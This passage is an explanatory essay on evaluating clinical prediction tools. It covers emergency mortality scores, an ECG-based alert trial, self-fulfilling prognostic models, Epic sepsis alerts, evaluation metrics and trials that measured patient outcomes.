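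van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, set out a pilot trial to see whether RISKINDEX would change care. Doctors assessed each patient as usual. A researcher then asked them how concerned they were about the patient, how ill the patient seemed, and whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the researcher also showed them the RISKINDEX, next to the average risk for emergency patients of the same age and sex, and asked if they wanted to change the treatment plan. The registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, lists the score's AUROC and these changes of plan as the primary outcomes.

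The results came out in *Nature Communications* in December 2025. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 90 of the 1,303 patients died within 31 days. RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), while the doctors' answers to the three questions had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76. Three standard severity scores did no better than the doctors. But only one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw the RISKINDEX had their treatment plan changed. Hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and length of stay were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

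The trial measured the score's effect on plans much more precisely than its effect on deaths. The score changed one plan among 644 patients, so the true rate of changes is very unlikely to be above 1%. Van Dam and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rate of 2%. The death rates are compatible with an effect between 2.6 percentage points fewer deaths with the score and 2.9 points more. A fall of 2.6 points would be more than a third of all deaths. It is hard to see how the score could have caused a fall that large by changing one plan, but the mortality figures alone don't rule it out.

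The trial also took place in a single hospital, and researchers recruited patients when they had time. Nearly all emergency patients in the Netherlands arrive through a general practitioner, a specialist or an ambulance crew, so someone has already judged how urgent their problem is. A score might add more in a country where patients can walk in, or for junior doctors, whose intuition was less accurate in the trial.

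### Why only one plan changed

Doctors may already have known what the score showed, as also happens with sepsis alerts, but this can explain at most about half of the cases. The score matched the doctor's expectation for 46.8% of patients, was higher than expected for 26.6%, and was lower for 24.6%. Doctors therefore saw an unexpected score for about 330 patients, but changed only one plan.

Timing may have mattered more, because doctors saw the score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, and people tend to stick with decisions they have already made. The researchers needed this order to record the doctors' intuition before the score could influence it. This made the comparison of accuracy fair, but it also made the score less likely to affect what doctors did. No group of doctors saw the score earlier, so the trial can't show how much difference the timing made.

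Late information does change plans when it implies a treatment. If a laboratory phones to say that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, the doctor will treat it, whatever the plan was. A high RISKINDEX doesn't imply a treatment, because it combines results the doctor can already see into one number without identifying which problem is putting the patient at risk. The questionnaire listed possible changes, such as further tests, a call to intensive care or a limit on treatment, but nothing linked any of them to a particular score.

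A surprisingly low score is also hard to act on. The model learned from patients who had received the hospital's usual care, so a low score means a low risk with that care. A patient with a serious infection may have a low risk of death because doctors will admit them and give them antibiotics. The score doesn't predict what would happen if they went home instead.

The lack of an attached action therefore looks like the best explanation, though MARS-ED did not test it. A study by Nahass and colleagues, described in Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, offers some support. It examined an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, staff who treat patients whose condition is worsening. The alert was associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths in hospital, though other differences in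 care could partly explain this. *Emergency AI faces workflow barriers*, a 2026 report, describes a more familiar result. A tool accurately predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed but had little effect on how the department worked.

### An alert followed by fewer deaths

The trial in Taiwan used an AI system that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomly assigned 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors to have the alert or not. With the alert, the doctor received an AI report and a warning message if the patient's predicted risk was above the 95th percentile for a reference population. About a tenth of emergency patients and inpatients were above that level, rather than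 5%, because they were sicker than the reference population.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the whole benefit came from the tenth of patients who had a warning, the hospitals avoided one death for about every 14 warnings.

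Among patients with high-risk ECGs, those in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the control group, and their hazard ratio for death was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The benefit was concentrated among patients whose doctors had a reason to act differently, as we would expect if the warnings caused it.

These results still call for caution. The confidence interval for the main result only just excludes no effect, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explained how the alert reduced deaths. Chance has probably exaggerated the fall in heart deaths. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, against 2.4% in the control group. If about a tenth of patients were at high risk, that is one or two deaths against roughly 20. A fall of more than 90% would be remarkable for a warning that doesn't prescribe any treatment. Lin and colleagues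 also disclose that many of them could benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software.

The way the trial randomised patients could bias the result in either direction. The same doctors treated both groups, so if the warnings taught them to recognise dangerous ECGs, they may have treated control patients better too, which would hide some of the benefit. But if intensive care beds were scarce, patients with a warning may have taken beds that control patients would otherwise have had, which would make the alert look better than it was.

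Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this one had lower mortality as its main goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. A single positive trial with a borderline confidence interval needs repeating elsewhere before hospitals can count on the same benefit.

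| | RISKINDEX (Maastricht) | ECG alert (Taiwan) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,303 | 15,965 |
| What doctors saw | A score for each patient, after making a plan | An AI report, with a warning for high-risk patients |
| Change in care | One treatment plan in 644 | More intensive care for high-risk patients |
| Deaths with the prediction | 7.0% in 31 days | 3.6% in 90 days |
| Deaths without it | 6.8% in 31 days | 4.3% in 90 days |

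The mortality results don't contradict each other, because MARS-ED was too small to reliably detect a 17% reduction like the one in Taiwan. At the death rate in Maastricht, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 13,500 patients, and MARS-ED had a tenth of that. The trials did differ in how doctors responded. This may be because a warning about one patient in ten is easier to act on than a number for every patient, but the trials also differed in their models, patients and health systems, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

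### Risk of death is not benefit from treatment

The value formula in the first section assumes that treatment brings the same benefit, b, to every patient who has the disease. A mortality score is harder to use because the benefit of treatment can rise or fall with the predicted risk. The decision depends on the patient's risk of death without the treatment minus the risk with it. A mortality score gives only one risk, usually the risk under the care similar patients received in the past.

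Imagine 300 patients in three equal groups, and an intensive care unit that could take any of them.

| Group | Deaths per 100 without intensive care | Deaths per 100 with it | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium risk | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| High risk | 80 | 79 | 1 |

A model that gives every patient the risk in the second column is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85, close to that of RISKINDEX in the trial. If the unit had only 100 places, giving them to the patients with the highest predicted risk would avoid one death. Allocating them by lottery would avoid six, and giving them to the medium-risk group would avoid 15.

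High-risk patients may gain little from treatment because their illness is too advanced or because the treatment can't affect what threatens them. In the control group of the Taiwan trial, ECGs that the model rated high-risk predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease, and treating the heart does little for someone dying of cancer.

For many treatments, though, risk is a good guide to who will benefit most. If a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks at every level of risk, it prevents eight heart attacks per 100 patients whose risk is 40%, but only one per 100 whose risk is 5%. Cholesterol-lowering drugs follow roughly this pattern, so it makes sense for doctors to offer them to people at high risk. In Taiwan, too, the patients with high-risk ECGs seem to have benefited most.

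The same predictions can therefore help or harm, depending on what the hospital knows about the treatment. In the table, a hospital that knows how much each group gains can use the score to find the medium-risk patients, which avoids nine more deaths than a lottery. If the hospital wrongly assumes that the sickest patients gain most, it will use the score to choose them and avoid five fewer deaths than a lottery. A more accurate model would not correct that assumption. The hospital would need evidence about how the effect of intensive care varies with risk, ideally from a randomised trial.

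### When deaths confirm the prediction

The mistake discussed so far is treating people who gain little from treatment. Doctors can also use a prediction of death to decide who should go without treatment when it is scarce, burdensome, or seems futile. For example, some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are designed to help doctors avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

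van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this can go wrong. In their imaginary example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

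Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When the hospital starts to use the model, the patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving radiotherapy, and 20 more of them die within six months. The two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model ranks patients better and its AUROC rises. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would think the model was doing well.

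A model that helps patients can become worse at ranking them by risk. Suppose that, without a preventive drug, 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk. Their risk falls to 15%, much closer to the other group's 10%, so the model is less able to separate the people who will have a heart attack from those who won't.

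| Use of the model | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 90 deaths | 110 deaths | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Give a preventive drug to high-risk patients | 40 heart attacks | 25 heart attacks | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged both models by their AUROC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that whether a model does harm in this way doesn't depend on how well it ranked patients before adoption. External validation, which means testing a model on patients from other hospitals, therefore offers no protection. In simulations, they found harmful models whose AUROC rose after adoption even when treatment effects were not extreme.

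A model's calibration can change once doctors use it, but the change doesn't show whether patients were helped or harmed. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and after adoption only 20% do. The heart attack model predicted a 30% risk for people whose risk is now 15%. Both models became miscalibrated because treatment changed and this affected outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the treatments it changed had no effect on the predicted outcome.

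They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because the proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If radiotherapy didn't affect survival, a survival model that led doctors to stop giving it would stay calibrated and still help patients by sparing them the side effects.

The theory also makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic, and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and never updates the model after adopting it. In real hospitals, doctors already treat some patients and not others, and they can overrule a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so they show that such harm is possible but not how often it happens.

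*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes another hypothetical case, which shows why such a mistake could last. When the lungs fail, a machine can add oxygen to the blood outside the body, a treatment called ECMO. In this case, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%, and the model puts people who have had a stem-cell transplant in that group. Without ECMO, more of them die. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

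A prediction can prevent doctors from learning even if it doesn't change whether the patient dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient dies, the record looks the same whether or not treatment could have saved them.

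This risk applies to scores like RISKINDEX, because doctors in MARS-ED could change their plans by limiting treatment, for example by ruling out resuscitation. A prediction of death led to more intensive care in Taiwan, but it could lead to less elsewhere. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by checking a model's accuracy in patients whose doctors did not see its output, as Lin and colleagues did with their control group. But van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI still focus on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam's group wants hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead.

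### How seldom evaluations use treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that the whole field has its priorities wrong, because developers train and test medical AI mostly on diagnosis, prognosis and expert opinion, and seldom on what happened to real patients after treatment. They write mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

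Their best evidence is a count based on a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 were nominally about treatment. Of these 789, 702 (89%) used guidelines or human opinion to judge the models' answers. Only 180 of the 4,609 evaluations focused on treatment and were reusable as benchmarks, and only 16 of those used real patient outcomes.

The usual substitutes for outcomes can also mislead. For example, Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about a real patient whose inflamed pancreas recovered after treatment with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They marked "ineffective" as the correct answer. This wrong answer passed both automated correctness checks from a published benchmark, because the checks rely on the drug's official label, which doesn't cover uses that regulators have not approved.

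Another example is HealthBench, a test in which the language model GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers. Its developer, OpenAI, reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases about whether an answer was factually accurate, each labelled by two doctors. They calculated that GPT-4.1 could reach the same level of agreement whether it was right every time or only 66% of the time.

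The count is convincing evidence that evaluations of language models rarely use treatment outcomes. It doesn't show how much harm this does, because a model tested only on diagnosis may still help patients. The figure of 16 also excludes studies that used real outcomes but can't be reused as benchmarks, which would usually include a randomised trial of a model in a hospital. The ivacaftor case shows that an error can get through the checks, but not how often this happens. For other kinds of medical AI, Topol's finding that none of 88 randomised trials had mortality as the main outcome is similar evidence, although not every useful tool should be expected to prevent deaths.

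Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test them on the results of randomised trials. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a model that doesn't adjust for this may make a good treatment look harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that researchers can estimate treatment effects from such records only if they can account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Otherwise they need large randomised trials.

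Kaul and Khurshid propose testing models mostly by having them predict the results of completed trials, because new trials with AI may raise ethical and practical difficulties. This would show whether a model can predict the effects of treatments, which a mortality score isn't designed to do. It would not show whether doctors act on the model's advice, which is where RISKINDEX failed. To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other caregivers have access to a model, then comparing the outcomes of all their patients. Doctors who see the warnings would then not also treat the control patients, although the two groups of patients could still compete for the same intensive care beds.

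## Sepsis alerts: predicting what clinicians already suspect

A high risk of sepsis points to a treatment, unlike a high risk of death. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and a delay of hours seems to matter. According to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, about 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, up to 270,000 of them die, and mortality rises by about 8% with each hour of delay in treatment.

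Doctors can be certain afterwards whether a patient had sepsis but are often unsure while it is developing, according to Karandeep Singh, a physician quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Many hospitals therefore use software that recalculates each patient's risk every few minutes and sends an alert when it is high.

Without an alert, the doctor would usually still recognise and treat the sepsis, but later. The only benefit of a correct alert is then that treatment starts some hours sooner. If the doctor has already ordered the antibiotics, the alert has no benefit, however accurate it is.

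### Learning from the doctor's orders

A doctor who suspects sepsis will usually order a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The doctor will often order antibiotics too. These orders go into the same electronic record that supplies the model's data, so a model can learn that patients with a new order for blood cultures often turn out to have sepsis. Its predictions will be accurate, but the doctor will already suspect sepsis by the time they arrive. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

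Epic Systems, whose software is used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and Singh points to a further problem in how Epic trained it. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as having sepsis, and when.

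Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In a study published in 2021, Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. Most of the flagged patients with sepsis received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis and did not receive timely antibiotics, so doctors would have had to evaluate about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have improved.

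### What was left before the first order

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first model's accuracy came from predictions made too late to help. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as the sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. American quality measures reward hospitals for treating sepsis early, which encourages doctors to act before the diagnosis is certain.

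Kamran and colleagues then calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

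In the last row, the model flagged roughly a fifth of patients, whether or not they went on to develop sepsis. A flagged patient therefore had about a 5% chance of sepsis, the same as the average patient, so the flag should not change the decision at any treatment threshold.

Leakage explains only part of the fall. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model, because the record contains less information. Before the first order for sepsis, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the lack of early information may explain more than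 half of Epic's drop. The cause makes little difference to a hospital deciding whether to use the alert, since neither model could identify sepsis before clinicians suspected it.

### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It uses a different method, an ensemble of decision trees, and Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version.

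Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. They compared the predictions with the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria, and with the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that came sooner. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

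| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over recognition, true positives | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

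The redesign largely addressed the criticism about timing. Excluding predictions made after clinicians recognized sepsis had lowered the first version's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 at Michigan, but it lowered the second version's only from 0.82 to 0.80. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because they defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency patients who were never admitted. Many of those patients were at very low risk, which makes it easier to rank patients by risk, and the first version also did better in this population, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. But on the same patients, the second version outperformed the first at every site, both for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria and for those made before clinicians recognized sepsis.

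The lead times are less impressive than they look because they cover only the patients the model caught, and about a quarter of those at Oregon had no lead time. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who became septic in the first hour before having a blood count, because the model can't score patients reliably in that hour without one. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, rather than 60%. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that no doctor needed an alert.

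An order is also an imperfect sign of when a doctor recognized sepsis. A doctor may suspect sepsis for an hour before ordering anything, and an alert in that hour would count as early. Doctors could also see the alerts during the study, and if an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and the new alert replaced an old one. They acknowledge that the definition leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so the study can't show whether the model would have found them.

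The study did not test whether the alerts helped patients, but a rough calculation for MetroHealth shows what they might achieve. About 9% of patients with sepsis there died in hospital. If mortality really rises by 8% of its value with each hour of delay, treating patients three hours sooner would lower mortality to about 7%. The hospital would then avoid one death for every 50 correct alerts, or every 250 flagged patients. This generously assumes that doctors act on every alert immediately and would otherwise have waited until their first recorded order.

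### How many alerts for each case

At the 60% sensitivity setting, the model flagged four to eight patients for each one who had sepsis. This encounter-level figure counts each hospital stay once, based on whether the model ever flagged the patient before sepsis began. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and doctors experience alerts one at a time. A prediction-level analysis judges each score by whether sepsis follows within a set period. By this measure, Wong and colleagues found that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

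Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for six hours on Monday, then stays below it until the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday. At the encounter level, this is one success. At the prediction level, with a score every 15 minutes and a 12-hour limit, it is 24 false alarms on Monday and 48 missed warnings on Wednesday. Patients with long stays also contribute far more scores, and they tend to have complicated illnesses that make sepsis harder to predict. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

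Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the two methods' results can differ. They ran the second version in the background for 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, without showing doctors the scores. When they counted each hospitalisation once, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they judged its predictions hour by hour, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one.

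They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For the others, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, which typically lasted only 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. A similar mismatch in observation time may have made the first version look worse in the study by Kamran and colleagues, where patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five. A longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score, which might help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

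Tuttle and colleagues calculated the hourly AUROC separately for each hour after admission, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Wong and colleagues pooled all the hours and found prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so giving higher scores to new arrivals probably raises a model's pooled AUROC, though doctors could do that without the model. The Boston hospitals also used the version Epic supplies before any local tuning.

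Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. In Boston, it lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. Muting would do less harm than this AUROC implies if doctors kept watching the patient after the first alert.

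The relevant count depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If a patient's first alert adds them to a list that a nurse reviews, the encounter-level figure is a reasonable guide. At a positive predictive value of 13%, the review is worth doing if its burden is less than about a seventh of the benefit of catching a case. If every alert interrupts a doctor, the relevant figure may be one true alert in 35, and the burden of each interruption must be less than a thirty-fourth of that benefit. A glance at the chart might meet that standard, but a course of antibiotics is much less likely to meet it. Interruptions also make doctors less willing to respond to the next alert, and many of the American trainees surveyed about their hospital's sepsis alerts found them disruptive and unhelpful.

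### What an alert adds to the doctor's decision

A high AUROC before recognition doesn't show how much better decisions could be with the alert than without it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues propose a way to calculate this from data. They define the complementary information value of a signal as

R(decision and signal) − R(decision alone)

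R is the highest expected payoff the ideal user from the first section could achieve with the information in brackets. The doctor's decision serves as a record of what the doctor knows.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. If treating a septic patient counts as one unit of benefit, a treatment threshold of 10% means that each unnecessary treatment subtracts a ninth of a unit. Without an alert, doctors suspect and treat 70 of the septic patients and 90 of the others, for a net benefit of 70 − 90/9 = 60 units. The hospital can choose one of three alerts.

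| Alert | Septic patients flagged (suspected + missed by doctors) | Other patients flagged (suspected + not suspected) | AUROC | Value without the doctor | Complementary information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 60 + 0 | 90 + 0 | 0.75 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 42 + 18 | 9 + 81 | 0.75 | 50 | 9 |
| Gap-filling | 0 + 20 | 0 + 90 | 0.55 | 10 | 10 |

The echo alert flags only patients whom doctors already suspect, so its flags never justify a different action and it adds nothing. The independent alert is equally accurate, but its errors are unrelated to the doctors'. Among the patients whom doctors don't suspect, it flags 18 with sepsis and 81 without. These flagged patients have an 18% chance of sepsis, which is high enough to treat, and treating them adds 18 − 81/9 = 9 units. The gap-filling alert ranks patients hardly better than chance, but it adds the most because doctors missed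 every case it finds.

The result also depends on when we record the doctor's decision. If the echo alert arrived three hours before the doctors suspected sepsis in anyone, they could treat 60 septic patients three hours sooner. A model that only predicts what doctors will later conclude can therefore be useful. This is the strongest argument for the second Epic model. Its AUROC before doctors recognized sepsis makes earlier treatment plausible, but Wong and colleagues did not calculate how much the alerts could improve decisions.

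To test their method, Guo and colleagues trained five image models on 12,228 chest X-rays to predict whether a patient's blood tests would show signs of heart strain or damage. They used radiologists' written reports as the human decision. On another 6,115 X-rays, they estimated the best payoff from the reports alone, from each model alone and from both together. Each model added information to the reports, and vice versa. A vision transformer added slightly more than the other models.

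The radiologists wrote their reports to describe the image to other doctors, not to predict a blood test, so the result doesn't mean they overlooked something they should have seen. The payoff also measured the accuracy of the predicted probability rather than what happened to patients.

An online experiment in the same paper tested whether complementary information improves people's decisions. The 421 participants guessed house prices, first alone and then with advice from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the participants couldn't interpret. That model had more complementary information and reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the other model's 6.0. When the advice also highlighted which features gave people new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. In separate data on spotting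 faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, but the judgements of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%. Doctors may likewise fail to use the complementary information in an alert.

### Trials with patient outcomes

Few studies of sepsis models measure patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts did.

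The strongest evidence of fewer deaths comes from SCREEN, a trial of a much simpler tool in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial included about 60,000 adults, and the alert went off when a patient had at least two of the three quick SOFA signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on.

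Wong and colleagues consider Epic's second version more accurate than the quick SOFA score, which SCREEN used, but SCREEN had a demanding procedure for responding to alerts. Under the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. The hospitals also trained their staff to respond. No group in SCREEN received the alert without this procedure, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the alert and how much from the procedure.

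The trial's design is also a reason for some caution. All the wards began with the alerts hidden, and five more wards switched them on every two months until all the wards were using them. The data on deaths with alerts on therefore came mostly from later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 into 2021 and overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The result depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the alerts from other changes over that period.

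*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) found no benefit from alerts based on machine-learning models that predicted which children would go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The trial covered 200,354 visits to four emergency departments, and the analysis included the 1,331 in which clinicians suspected sepsis. Within an hour of that suspicion, 39.0% of children in the alert group and 38.9% in the control group had received both antibiotics and fluids. Rates of shock were also similar, with an odds ratio of 1.12 (confidence interval 0.53 to 2.46).

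The main outcome could have missed a benefit, though, because it measured time from when clinicians suspected sepsis. An alert that made them suspect it two hours earlier would not have improved the result. Earlier suspicion should have reduced the number of children who went into shock, but the confidence interval includes both a 47% fall in the odds of shock and a doubling. Clinicians said they found the tool valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months later.

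In adults, alerts have sped up treatment in several trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes two. In a Thai hospital, a model with an AUROC of 0.93 raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. But the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, because doctors there were already quick, and saving four minutes seems unlikely to prevent many deaths. In the other trial, with 598 emergency patients, a warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The initial delay was longer than in the Thai hospital, and the message went to someone who could help get the drug to the patient.

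An alert can help doctors who already suspect sepsis if they have forgotten part of the treatment. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial that paged doctors when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing a recommended step in the first three hours. Of 670 patients in the paging group, 22.7% received all the recommended care, compared with 17.1% of 707 controls. Mortality was 8.4% and 8.3% respectively, but the trial was too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths. In both groups, more than two-thirds of patients had no bacteria in any of their cultures. Some may have had infections that the cultures missed, but others probably didn't need antibiotics, so prompting faster treatment can also lead to unnecessary antibiotic use.

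Studies without randomisation are more favourable to alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the introduction of COMPOSER, a well-known American system that alerts nurses. Another, TREWS, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and its developers linked prompt confirmation of an alert by a clinician to lower mortality. But clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is straightforward, and those patients might have done better anyway.

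Before-and-after comparisons have a different weakness, because sepsis care has been improving for other reasons. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients from four groups of English hospitals to estimate how much this affects the results. Three of the groups introduced sepsis screening tools, one of which was paper-based. The unadjusted odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards in every group. After adjustment for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in only two of the three groups with screening tools.

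## Prioritising chest X-rays: earlier information in a slow pathway

A hospital can start treating sepsis soon after a doctor orders it, so an alert that comes three hours earlier can bring treatment forward by up to three hours. Treatment for lung cancer takes much longer to arrange. In Britain, a general practitioner (GP) usually sends a patient with suspicious symptoms for a chest X-ray. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer reads it. If it looks abnormal, the patient has a CT scan, sees a lung specialist and has further tests such as a biopsy before doctors can recommend treatment.

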